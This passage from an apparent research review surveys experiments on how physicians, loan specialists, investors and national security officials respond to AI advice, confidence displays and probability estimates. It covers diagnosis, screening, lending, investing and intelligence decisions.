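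Written explanations also helped physicians know when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the explanations.

The order of presentation had no detectable effect on the accuracy of final answers in either group. The evidence that people defer more when they see the advice first comes from counting "deferential" participants, who gave a wrong answer every time the AI was wrong. Putting the advice first raised their share among the public by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other differences. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. That is roughly four people, because the experiment divided its 153 physicians among eight versions, with about 19 in each.

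The count is also a poor measure of deference among the physicians. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 75% chance of missing all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. The measure works better for the public, because a person who was right 70% of the time alone would have only a 9% chance of missing both of the cases the AI got wrong.

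In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which accompanied the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu says the order effect was visible "even among physicians". That makes it reasonable to ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis first, which preserves a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them. But the trial does not show that this would improve their diagnoses.

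### Patients who would follow wrong advice

Patients often consult a chatbot before they see a doctor, so nobody checks the advice before they act on it. PsyPost describes an MIT study in which members of the public trusted an AI's medical answers even when they were inaccurate, and said they were willing to follow them. Participants reacted about as favorably to these answers as to those from doctors, and sometimes more so. They trusted accurate AI answers more if the researchers said a doctor had provided them.

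Digital Health Insights attributes the effect to smooth, jargon-free explanations that sound complete, because people without medical training cannot spot the errors in them. Hedges reduced this kind of agreement in Kim's experiment, though its participants were answering general medical questions. The MIT participants only said what they would do, and people may be more careful about their own bodies.

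The harm such advice does depends on what it recommends. An unnecessary visit to a doctor takes some of a patient's time and money but gives her a second opinion. Advice that persuades her to do nothing is more dangerous. If she believes that a melanoma is a harmless mole, she may lose the chance of a cure, and no professional will notice the error because she never makes an appointment.

### From diagnosis to treatment

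Two doctors can agree on a diagnosis and rightly choose different treatments. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gives the example of a two-centimeter lump in a lung. A doctor might order an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back for follow-up, but only repeat scans for one who does not have long to live. To choose, the doctor needs both a probability of cancer and a treatment threshold, which is how high that probability must be to justify acting.

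In this trial, conducted between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 American physicians decided how to manage five written cases based on real patients. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those with only ordinary resources such as Google. On questions specifically about management decisions, the scores were 40.5% and 33.4%. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

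The scoring didn't penalize bad decisions, so a physician who recommended a sensible test and a needless operation would score as well as one who recommended only the test. To compensate, the researchers separately rated how harmful the answers could be. They judged that 4.2% of answers given with GPT-4 were highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% without it, and that 7.7% and 7.5%, respectively, could cause severe harm. They concluded that GPT-4 made little or no difference to harm, but the cases contained no planted errors to test whether physicians could resist bad advice.

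In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would stop trusting an AI once treatment results contradicted it. They recruited physicians online for two experiments and analyzed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

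The labels were wrong in both experiments, because the drug had the same effect on all patients. In the first, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Drug | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Physicians' rating of effectiveness | True effectiveness |
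|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average physician withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients labeled less sensitive. Nearly seven of those patients would have recovered with the drug but did not recover without it. When the drug was useless, the average physician gave it to about 35 of the 60 patients, and most physicians believed it helped. The researchers had mentioned no side effects, so giving it may have seemed harmless.

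Following the labels also made it harder for physicians to discover that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that patients recovered just as often without the drug.

The physicians had some excuse for trusting the labels, since they knew nothing else about the patients, had never heard of the disease, and may have assumed that someone had already tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group with unlabeled patients or with labels from a human expert. In their earlier study, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels not described as coming from an AI, so any official-looking classification might have this effect. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were not significantly more likely to give the drug.

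### When distrust leads to more treatment

Distrust of an AI can also lead to needless treatment if the AI advises against it. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians about imaginary patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics, both before and after they saw a test result. Some physicians saw a result from an ordinary urine dipstick test, while others saw one from an AI tool.

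The researchers told physicians that both tests detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of uninfected patients, so physicians should have responded to both in the same way. Instead, they changed their estimates 41% less after a result from the AI than after one from the other test, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI.

By Bayes' rule, a positive result from either test should double the odds of infection (0.8/0.4 = 2) and a negative one should cut them to a third (0.2/0.6 = 1/3). Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight physicians actually gave to each kind of result. For a patient whose initial probability of infection is 60%, those weights produce the following estimates:

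| Test result | Correct probability | Typical estimate after a dipstick | Typical estimate after the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 75% | 76% | 73% |
| Negative | 33% | 30% | 45% |

A doctor who prescribes antibiotics when she thinks infection is at least 40% likely would drop a planned prescription after a negative dipstick but keep it after a negative AI result, because only the dipstick lowers her estimate below that threshold. The physicians' actual prescribing followed this pattern. After a negative result, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription if the result came from the AI rather than a dipstick. After a positive result, the source made no significant difference.

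Physicians also counted the same evidence twice. In a later part of the experiment, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick. These physicians changed their estimates by about as much as those told the results were independent. Adding a positive dipstick to an equally accurate positive AI result almost doubled prescribing, although it provided no new information. Doctors could make a similar mistake with the traffic light in the Pakistani trial if they treated three language models with similar training as three independent opinions.

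Fear of blame probably had little to do with these results. When physicians explained how they had used the AI, none mentioned liability, and malpractice lawsuits are extremely rare in Denmark. American doctors might respond differently. Prescribing an antibiotic is easier to reverse than most medical decisions, because a laboratory culture gives a definite answer within two to four days and the patient can then stop taking the drug. But by then she has already been exposed to its side effects, and each needless course contributes to antibiotic resistance.

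### Recalls and biopsies in breast screening

Results from breast screening, where doctors' decisions affected real patients, are much more favorable to AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had mammograms with either AI support or standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

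According to epocrates, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so about 15 in every 1,000 of them had a false alarm. An earlier analysis of the trial, cited in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, found that when radiologists used AI support, 28.3% of the women they recalled for further tests had cancer, compared with 24.8% without it.

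These radiologists did not accept false alarms more readily, although the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues might suggest that they would. One reason is that the software was probably much more accurate than the simulated AI in that experiment, which was wrong 30% of the time. The score was also used differently, since a high score brought in a second radiologist to check the mammogram instead of leading to immediate action. A suspicious mammogram also leads first to further tests, which give doctors several chances to correct a mistake before surgery.

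The trial shows that a hospital can use AI risk scores to find more cancers without recalling more healthy women. Because it tested the whole system at once, it cannot show how radiologists would have behaved if the same software had displayed no score.

Studies without random assignment found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance* reports that in Denmark, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screenings after AI was introduced. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. With AI, 64.5% of biopsies found cancer, compared with 59.2% without it. If a biopsy confirmed every cancer, doctors performed about 10.4 biopsies per 1,000 women with AI and 9.6 without it, of which about 3.7 and 3.9 found no cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for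 cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that two radiologists read each mammogram independently in the German program, and that a conference may decide difficult cases. A single radiologist who trusts the AI too much therefore cannot easily send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

A biopsy can confirm that a tumor is cancer, but not that it would have harmed the patient. Some cancers grow so slowly that surgery is needless, and neither the patient nor her surgeon will ever know that it was. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the Swedish trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 1.4. Yet the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI (1.55 versus 1.76, according to HealthDay, 2026), and the difference was not statistically significant. Many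 of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, when treatment could have been harder, and some might never have caused symptoms. According to the position paper, a benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small but had already begun to invade nearby tissue. Counting the needless operations would require following both groups of women for many more years.

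## Experiments with loans and investments

Some of these questions are easier to study with financial decisions, because researchers can let participants win or lose real money and can use old loan applications whose outcomes are known. But financial decisions vary widely in how hard they are to reverse, and some can be easier or harder to reverse than they look.

### Which financial acts are hard to undo

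An investor who buys shares in a large company and changes her mind an hour later can't make the seller take them back, but she can usually sell them to someone else at nearly the same price, so undoing the purchase costs her little. However, she can't undo a loss that happens while she owns the shares. If shares she bought for $1,000 fall to $700, she gets only $700 by selling them.

Borrowing can make a temporary loss permanent. Suppose an investor buys $1,000 of shares with $500 of her own money and $500 borrowed from her broker. If the shares fall to $700, her own stake is $200, or 29% of their value. If the broker requires 30% and she has no more money to put in, it can sell the shares to protect its loan. After the sale, she gains nothing if the price returns to $1,000 a week later, whereas an investor who had not borrowed could have waited for the recovery.

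A lender can usually reconsider an approval until it pays out the money. After that, it relies on the borrower to repay unless it can pass the risk to someone else. As *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) describes, American lenders often sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies whose software also recommends which loans to approve. A favorable recommendation makes a loan easier to sell, although the lender remains liable if the loan breaks the rules. A loan officer therefore has a reason to follow the software regardless of whether the borrower will repay.

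Some investors also think they can recover losses when they can't. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports on research by Britain's financial regulator among people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. Of these, 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on an AI's output, and 32% thought an official scheme would compensate them if the AI's advice harmed them. The regulator does not regulate general-purpose chatbots.

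Expecting compensation for a loss lowers the decision threshold. An investment that will either gain or lose $100 is worth making if the chance of a gain is above 50%. Someone who expects to get back $80 of any loss would invest if that chance were above about 17%. The research does not show whether the people who expected compensation were the ones willing to rely on AI alone.

### A yes-or-no signal for loan specialists

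In the fall of 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States, with an average of 12 years in lending. Each reviewed simplified versions of 60 real applications to the lender Home Credit, estimated the chance that the applicant would pay on time, and approved or denied the loan. The decisions were hypothetical, but participants earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid or denied one that the borrower had not.

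The researchers compared five displays. One had no AI, and another gave the AI's score as a probability. The other three showed only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. Replacing a detailed score with a few broad categories is called *coarsening*.

Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. The 50% cutoff also did better than the other two cutoffs, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the full score. When they could choose a display, more than half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the full score.

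An example shows how less information can help. Suppose the AI correctly estimates that four equally common groups of applicants have a 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% chance of repaying. A loan officer thinks every applicant has a 30% chance, and her impression adds nothing to what the AI already knows. She should ignore it, but she averages it with the AI's figure and approves anyone whose average is above 50%.

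With a yes-or-no signal, she learns only whether the score is above 50%. She knows that applicants above the cutoff repay 75% of the time on average and those below it 25%, so she averages her 30% estimate with whichever figure applies.

| AI's score | Her estimate with the full score | Decision | Her estimate with yes or no | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Deny | 27.5% | Deny |
| 40% | 35% | Deny | 27.5% | Deny |
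| 60% | 45% | Deny | 52.5% | Approve |
| 90% | 60% | Approve | 52.5% | Approve |

When the officer sees the full score, she wrongly denies applicants scored at 60%, and 70% of her decisions are right. The yes-or-no signal groups these applicants with those at 90%, so she approves both, and 75% of her decisions are right, the best anyone could do with these scores. An officer who started with an impression of 70% would make the opposite mistake, approving applicants at 40%, and the signal would correct that too.

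Coarsening the score can also make decisions worse. If the officer's impression were 20% instead of 30%, her estimate after a "yes" would be 47.5%, and she would deny everyone. With the full score, she would still approve applicants scored at 90%, so switching to the yes-or-no signal would lower her accuracy from 70% to 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if a designer knows what a person with biased beliefs thinks about a case, some yes-or-no signal will always lead to better decisions than the full score. Designers seldom know this, so Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend putting the cutoff where the AI's score alone would justify approving the loan. They show that this is close to the best choice if few people are near the point of ignoring the signal and those who follow it are fairly typical.

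Coarsening worked better in the experiment because the specialists' judgments added no useful information to the AI's score, so anything that made them follow the AI more closely would have raised their accuracy. In the fact-checking research by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, coarsening did not improve on the full probability. This may be because fact-checkers could search the internet and often found good evidence of their own. A loan officer who has noticed a forged payslip also has evidence that the score may not reflect, and she cannot tell from a plain "yes" whether the AI was nearly certain or almost undecided.

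In the simulated chemical plant, by contrast, students did better with a graded alarm than with a two-level one. The two-level alarm's red alerts were wrong too often to justify a repair, while the loan signal's cutoff was at the right threshold.

Men and women did equally well without AI assistance, but men gained almost four times as much accuracy from it. Less experienced specialists also gained more than experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore used each specialist's past decisions to predict which cutoff would suit that person. They estimate that personal cutoffs would add another 2.5 points of accuracy.

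### A cutoff for real losses

The 50% cutoff was right because the experiment rewarded correct approvals and correct denials equally. If a bank instead earns $1,000 from a loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on one that is not, it should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 6,000/7,000, or about 86%. A signal with a 50% cutoff would still mark applicants with a 60% chance of repaying "yes", and lending to them would lose the bank $1,800 per loan on average.

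The bank can fix this by moving the cutoff to 86%, but whoever chooses that number then sets the decision threshold for every officer who follows the signal. Overstated scores also become harder to notice, because the officer sees the same "yes" for an applicant at 86% as for one at 99%. If applicants scored at 86% repay only 80% of the time, the bank loses an average of $400 on each loan to them. Such errors are plausible because of the selective labels problem: Dreyfuss and Hoong's AI learned only from applicants whom Home Credit had accepted, so its scores could be less reliable for people a lender would normally refuse.

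A single cutoff also doesn't allow for waiting. Like a doctor who can order a test, an officer who can ask for more documents needs two thresholds, with the doubtful cases between them. The software used by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has similar categories, such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The experiment had no middle category and didn't let specialists investigate further, so it can't show whether a three-way signal would keep the gain in accuracy while preventing hasty loans.

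### Preferences and advice on investments

Investors can follow advice partway, unlike loan officers who must either approve or deny a loan. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's in London, used investment decisions to measure the influence of human and AI advisers. Their three experiments, with more than 1,250 people, appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* and were reported by SecurityLab, a Russian news site, in November 2026. Participants chose how much real money to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could then change the amount. Most had said beforehand that they would prefer a human adviser, but they moved about as far toward the AI's advice as toward a human's.

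A poster on what appear to be the first two experiments, Musso and Kappes's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), gives more detail. The 138 people in one experiment made 32 investments each, and the 578 in the other made 26. The researchers calculated the *weight of advice*:

(final amount − first amount) / (advised amount − first amount).

In the first experiment, participants moved an average of 43% of the way from their initial choice to the adviser's recommendation. Someone who planned to invest $40 and was advised to invest $80 would typically end up investing about $57.

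People preferred human advisers only slightly, which makes it less surprising that the preference had little effect. On a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human, the average in the first experiment was 57. People with strong preferences did follow their favored adviser more. However, SecurityLab reports that in one of the three experiments, low trust in AI made people more likely to want a human adviser but no less responsive to the AI's advice. An organization therefore can't assume that employees who say they distrust AI will resist its recommendations. The researchers did not test whether the advice was good, so the experiments do not show whether people should have resisted it.

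In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 3,700 people took part, and the share who chose the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling participants that a bank provided the chatbot and would profit from the bad choice made no difference. Human advisers who were paid to persuade them had less influence than the chatbot.

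A changed attitude to risk can't explain this result, because the worse fund paid less whatever happened. The chatbot must have misled people about the funds or persuaded them to stop comparing the funds. When it promoted the better fund, it raised correct choices by more than 20 points.

Records of real trades also show a benefit. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors whose wealth-management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant shifted their investments toward index funds by 7.6 percentage points and reduced the return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average. Baldinger had considered the possibility that AI would instead make people more confident in picking individual stocks. Investors chose whether to use the assistant, so some may already have been planning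 to diversify, though Baldinger's method compares changes over time to reduce this problem.

### Stated confidence and the size of a stake

None of these investment studies tested whether people invest more when an AI sounds surer. They mostly varied who gave the advice, as did two others. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) compared recommendations from ChatGPT with those from a financial professional in three experiments with 1,176 people. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) gave customers of a large European savings bank advice from an AI alone or from an AI and a human together. Few experiments appear to vary an AI adviser's stated confidence and measure the amount invested, the trades made or the risk taken. Dhuliawala's betting game, in which people bet less after an AI's confident mistakes, comes close, but people could bet at most 10 cents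 on a question.

The gap matters because confidence should affect the size of an investment as well as the decision to make one. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly derived a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, a person with a probability p of winning should bet a fraction

2p − 1

of her money. At 75% she should bet half of it, and at 95% she should bet nine-tenths.

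Suppose the true probability of winning is 75% but the AI displays 95%. An investor with $1,000 makes four even-money bets and wins three, as expected at 75%. She ends with about $1,688 if she bets half her money each time, but about $686 if she trusts the display and bets nine-tenths. Betting is justified at either probability, so an experiment that recorded only whether she bet would not detect the loss from betting too much.

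### When the AI predicts the person's own choice

An AI can also influence a financial choice without giving any advice. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered participants two boxes. Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. This is a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory.

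The four studies involved 1,305 people in all. In the first, 41 of 100 participants gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel rather than the AI determined the contents. In the second, 42–45% gave it up with the AI and 15% with a random process, although the AI had not actually predicted anything.

Giving up the dollar can make sense to someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks the AI is right with probability q, whichever option she chooses, she expects

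3q dollars from Box B alone, and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from both boxes.

Box B alone then pays more on average if q is above two-thirds. But participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at only about 62% on average, which gives an expected $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both boxes. Those who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who kept it did. Naito and Shirado conclude that believing in the AI's accuracy was not enough to explain the choice, and suggest that its prediction changed how people reasoned.

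This is quite different from the effect of a confidence estimate. Participants saw neither the prediction nor any figure for its accuracy, and the prediction was about their own behavior. A surgeon's decision doesn't change whether a lump is malignant, so she has no reason to treat that decision as evidence about the lump. A closer parallel in lending would be a borrower who stops trying to repay after learning that software predicts she will default, but the researchers did not test this. Showing participants an accuracy figure could well strengthen the effect, since at 90% accuracy the same reasoning gives an expected payoff of $2.70 for taking Box B alone and $1.30 for taking both boxes.

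Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In imaginary situations such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 27% of the time when an AI had predicted their behavior, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. People with greater AI literacy were more likely to give up the dollar.

In the last study, people chose five times and learned the result after each round. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Fewer people chose only Box B as the rounds went on, but 31% still did in the fifth round and received nothing.

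## Survey experiments on intelligence and national security decisions

Governments also take irreversible action, such as a raid or an air strike, based on intelligence analysts' estimates. Researchers have studied how officials respond to these estimates using survey experiments, in which participants read about an imaginary decision and say what they would support. Most of this research concerns estimates from human analysts, not AI. It is still useful because it compares different ways of presenting the same estimate, and because many participants were experienced officers and civilian officials.

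### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether to express probabilities as percentages. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency wondered in the 1970s why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did.

Intelligence failures before the 2003 invasion of Iraq led to stricter rules. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence in a judgment and explain the basis for it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, replaced that directive in 2015 with a new version, *Analytic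 Standards*. It later amended this version to require annual training.

The directive separates likelihood from analytic confidence. Analysts express likelihood with standard phrases such as "very likely", whose range starts at 80%. They may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst might write that hostages are very likely in a particular building, and then add that she has low confidence in this judgment because it depends on a single informant. British analysts make a similar distinction, using a "Probability Yardstick" for likelihood and a separate Analytical Confidence Rating (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*).

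Intelligence agencies have several reasons for preferring words to numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) cites a 2007 American intelligence estimate, which stated that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In a 2015 memorandum, the DIA rejected percentages altogether. Some scholars also argue that analysts naturally think about uncertainty in words rather than numbers. Another possible reason is that vague language lets analysts reinterpret a judgment after it turns out to be wrong.

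Vague language makes it hard to tell whether a probability is high enough to justify acting. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". The best prospect could have been a 20% chance or an 80% chance, and President Obama could not judge whether the surge was worthwhile without knowing which.

### Words and numbers in a hostage rescue

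Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the fear that numbers create an illusion of rigor. If the fear is justified, officials who see percentages should be more willing to support risky action and less willing to wait for more information. Percentages might also exaggerate their reactions, making good odds look better and bad odds look worse.

In August 2015 the researchers surveyed 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the American public. About 62% of the officials were American military officers, mostly at the level of lieutenant colonel or colonel. The rest were civilian officials and foreign officers.

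In the first experiment, 208 officials at the National War College and 1,458 members of the public evaluated a hypothetical hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some participants saw every probability in words and others saw percentages. They rated their support for the operation and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only one version of the hostage scenario.

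In that version, ISIS is holding three American aid workers. Analysts think it is "likely" (or 65% likely) that the hostages are in a particular compound in Syria. If they are, it is "very likely" (80%) that special forces can rescue them. There is an even chance that American soldiers will be wounded or killed, and ISIS will almost certainly kill the hostages if the raid fails.

| Participants | Operation | Change in support when probabilities were numerical |
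|---|---|---|
| War College officials | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| War College officials | Hostage rescue, 65% version | −0.92 |
| Air University officials | Hostage rescue, 65% version | −0.81 |
| Public | All three | −0.45 |
| Public | Hostage rescue, 65% version | −0.98 |

Giving the odds in numbers rather than words also made people more willing to wait. Among the Air University officials, average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Numbers reduced support for action most when the odds were middling and did not significantly increase it when the odds were good, so they did not exaggerate people's reactions in both directions.

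The evidence that percentages make officials more cautious comes mainly from the hostage scenario. In the drone strike scenario, the closest parallel to an AI system's target recommendation, percentages hardly changed War College officials' average support (−0.08). But the experiment also provides no evidence that percentages make officials more willing to act.

Readers given the figures 65% and 80% may be more cautious partly because they can multiply them and find that the raid has only about a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home. Readers given "likely" and "very likely" can't do this calculation, and the two phrases together may sound like good odds. They may also take the words to mean higher probabilities than the researchers intended. An older review cited by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that people typically take "likely" to mean 69% and "very likely" to mean 85%, which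 would give the raid a 59% chance. Under either explanation, numbers would reduce support by lowering people's estimate of the raid's chance of success, without changing the chance they require.

Another possibility is that people dislike basing grave decisions on numbers. The researchers leave this open, but they found no sign that numbers confused people. Participants who saw percentages were slightly more confident in their evaluations, though the difference was not significant. The researchers also point out that caution is not always right, because it is sometimes better to act on incomplete information.

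People can also notice disagreements in numerical estimates that they would miss in verbal ones. When President Obama heard estimates of 95% and 60% that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, he asked why they differed. If both sides had said "likely", he might not have known they disagreed. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, answered that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a series of successes, while his own experience with the Iraq estimates had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

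### Officials' own estimates

People who produce estimates seem to be less accurate when they use percentages instead of words. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked the War College officials and 1,561 members of the public to judge the chances that various statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some participants gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases between "remote" and "almost certain". The researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same scale. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap among the public was 11%.

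Excessive certainty explained the difference. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, while their phrases, converted to percentages, were 19 points away. One likely reason is that a person with a small doubt starts at 100% and comes down to 90% or 95%, but would express the same doubt in words as "very likely", which was scored as about 80% in this experiment. Part of the gap may also come from the conversion, since officials may have meant something different by the phrases than the researchers assumed. Under another scoring method, the officials' gap shrank to 6%. Using numbers worsened results most for the least accurate participants. Among those with better than average accuracy, the format made no significant difference.

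A much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), found severe overconfidence in both numerical and verbal estimates. It analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO members and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. When they used words, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

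If the security agency's officials were this overconfident about its employees, 100 accusations made at 90% confidence would catch 57 spies and ruin 43 innocent people. With a gain of 1 for each spy caught and a loss of 4 for each innocent person accused, the total would be −115, but the officials would expect 50.

The officials had some knowledge of the subjects, since statements they considered more probable were true more often. But they were so overconfident that their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have received for answering 50% every time. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

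Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were considering. For example, he asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. An official who is asked only whether an employee is a spy may therefore give a higher probability of guilt than one who is asked whether she is innocent. Friedman recommends considering several explanations at once. In 2002, analysts focused on whether Iraq wanted aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but Iraq was using them for conventional rockets.

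Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence. Before the survey, randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been far too certain and saw a graph showing this. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials without the training, and almost all the improvement came from making less extreme estimates. But the trained group still scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

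Friedman's data come from quick survey answers, and analysts who spend weeks on a report may do better. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident on the whole. He advises officials to treat something that seems likely as closer to 60% than to 90%. An official who followed this advice and required 80% certainty would usually have to look for more evidence before acting on intuition.

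### Low confidence in a probable threat

A "low confidence" label can hold officials back even when they believe a threat is real. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush in 2007 about the reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden recalls saying that "of course" it was part of a weapons program. But the CIA had found no plant for reprocessing the reactor's fuel and no effort to build a weapon, so he could offer this judgment only with low confidence. In Hayden's account, this made a strike very difficult to justify under Bush's policy, which required an imminent threat, and Bush decided not to attack.

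Waiting also had little downside in this case, so the label was not the only reason for restraint. A survey experiment can vary these reasons separately to estimate how much each one matters, which isn't possible with a single case.

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran a survey experiment in August 2016 with 223 officials at the National War College. The officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot. For each scenario, they received one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart. They also learned whether the analysts had much or little reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change the estimate.

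Officials supported action more when the probability was higher, when analysts agreed, and when further investigation was unlikely to change the estimate. More reliable evidence also seemed to increase support, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The prospect of learning more had its greatest effect on whether officials wanted to wait, as option value theory predicts. The table shows officials' average agreement, on a seven-point scale, that decision makers should gather more information first.

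| | Investigation could change the estimate | Investigation would change little |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When the analysts disagreed, officials wanted to wait almost as much when further investigation would barely change the estimate as when it could change it. This is hard to justify by the value of information alone, because waiting is risky. In the hostage scenario, for example, the rebels might move their captives. Officials may have doubted the analysts' claim that nothing more could be learned, or felt that they could not defend a disputed decision in public. A display that shows disagreement between AI models might likewise lead people to delay action even when no further evidence is available.

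Ordinary people can also make these distinctions. In a second experiment, 1,000 Americans made political forecasts and rated how much reliable information they had, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much further study might change their answer. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns from question to question. Asking analysts or users for separate ratings therefore seems practical. The experiment does not show whether AI systems could produce equally meaningful ratings.

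### From human estimates to AI scores

None of these experiments involved AI advice, but some of their lessons probably apply to it. Officials can respond sensibly to a percentage, and they can use information about the quality of the evidence if someone provides it. Their overconfidence will also affect how they combine an AI's estimate with their own judgment. An official who is 90% sure of a claim that has a 57% chance of being true may dismiss a well-calibrated AI that disagrees with her.

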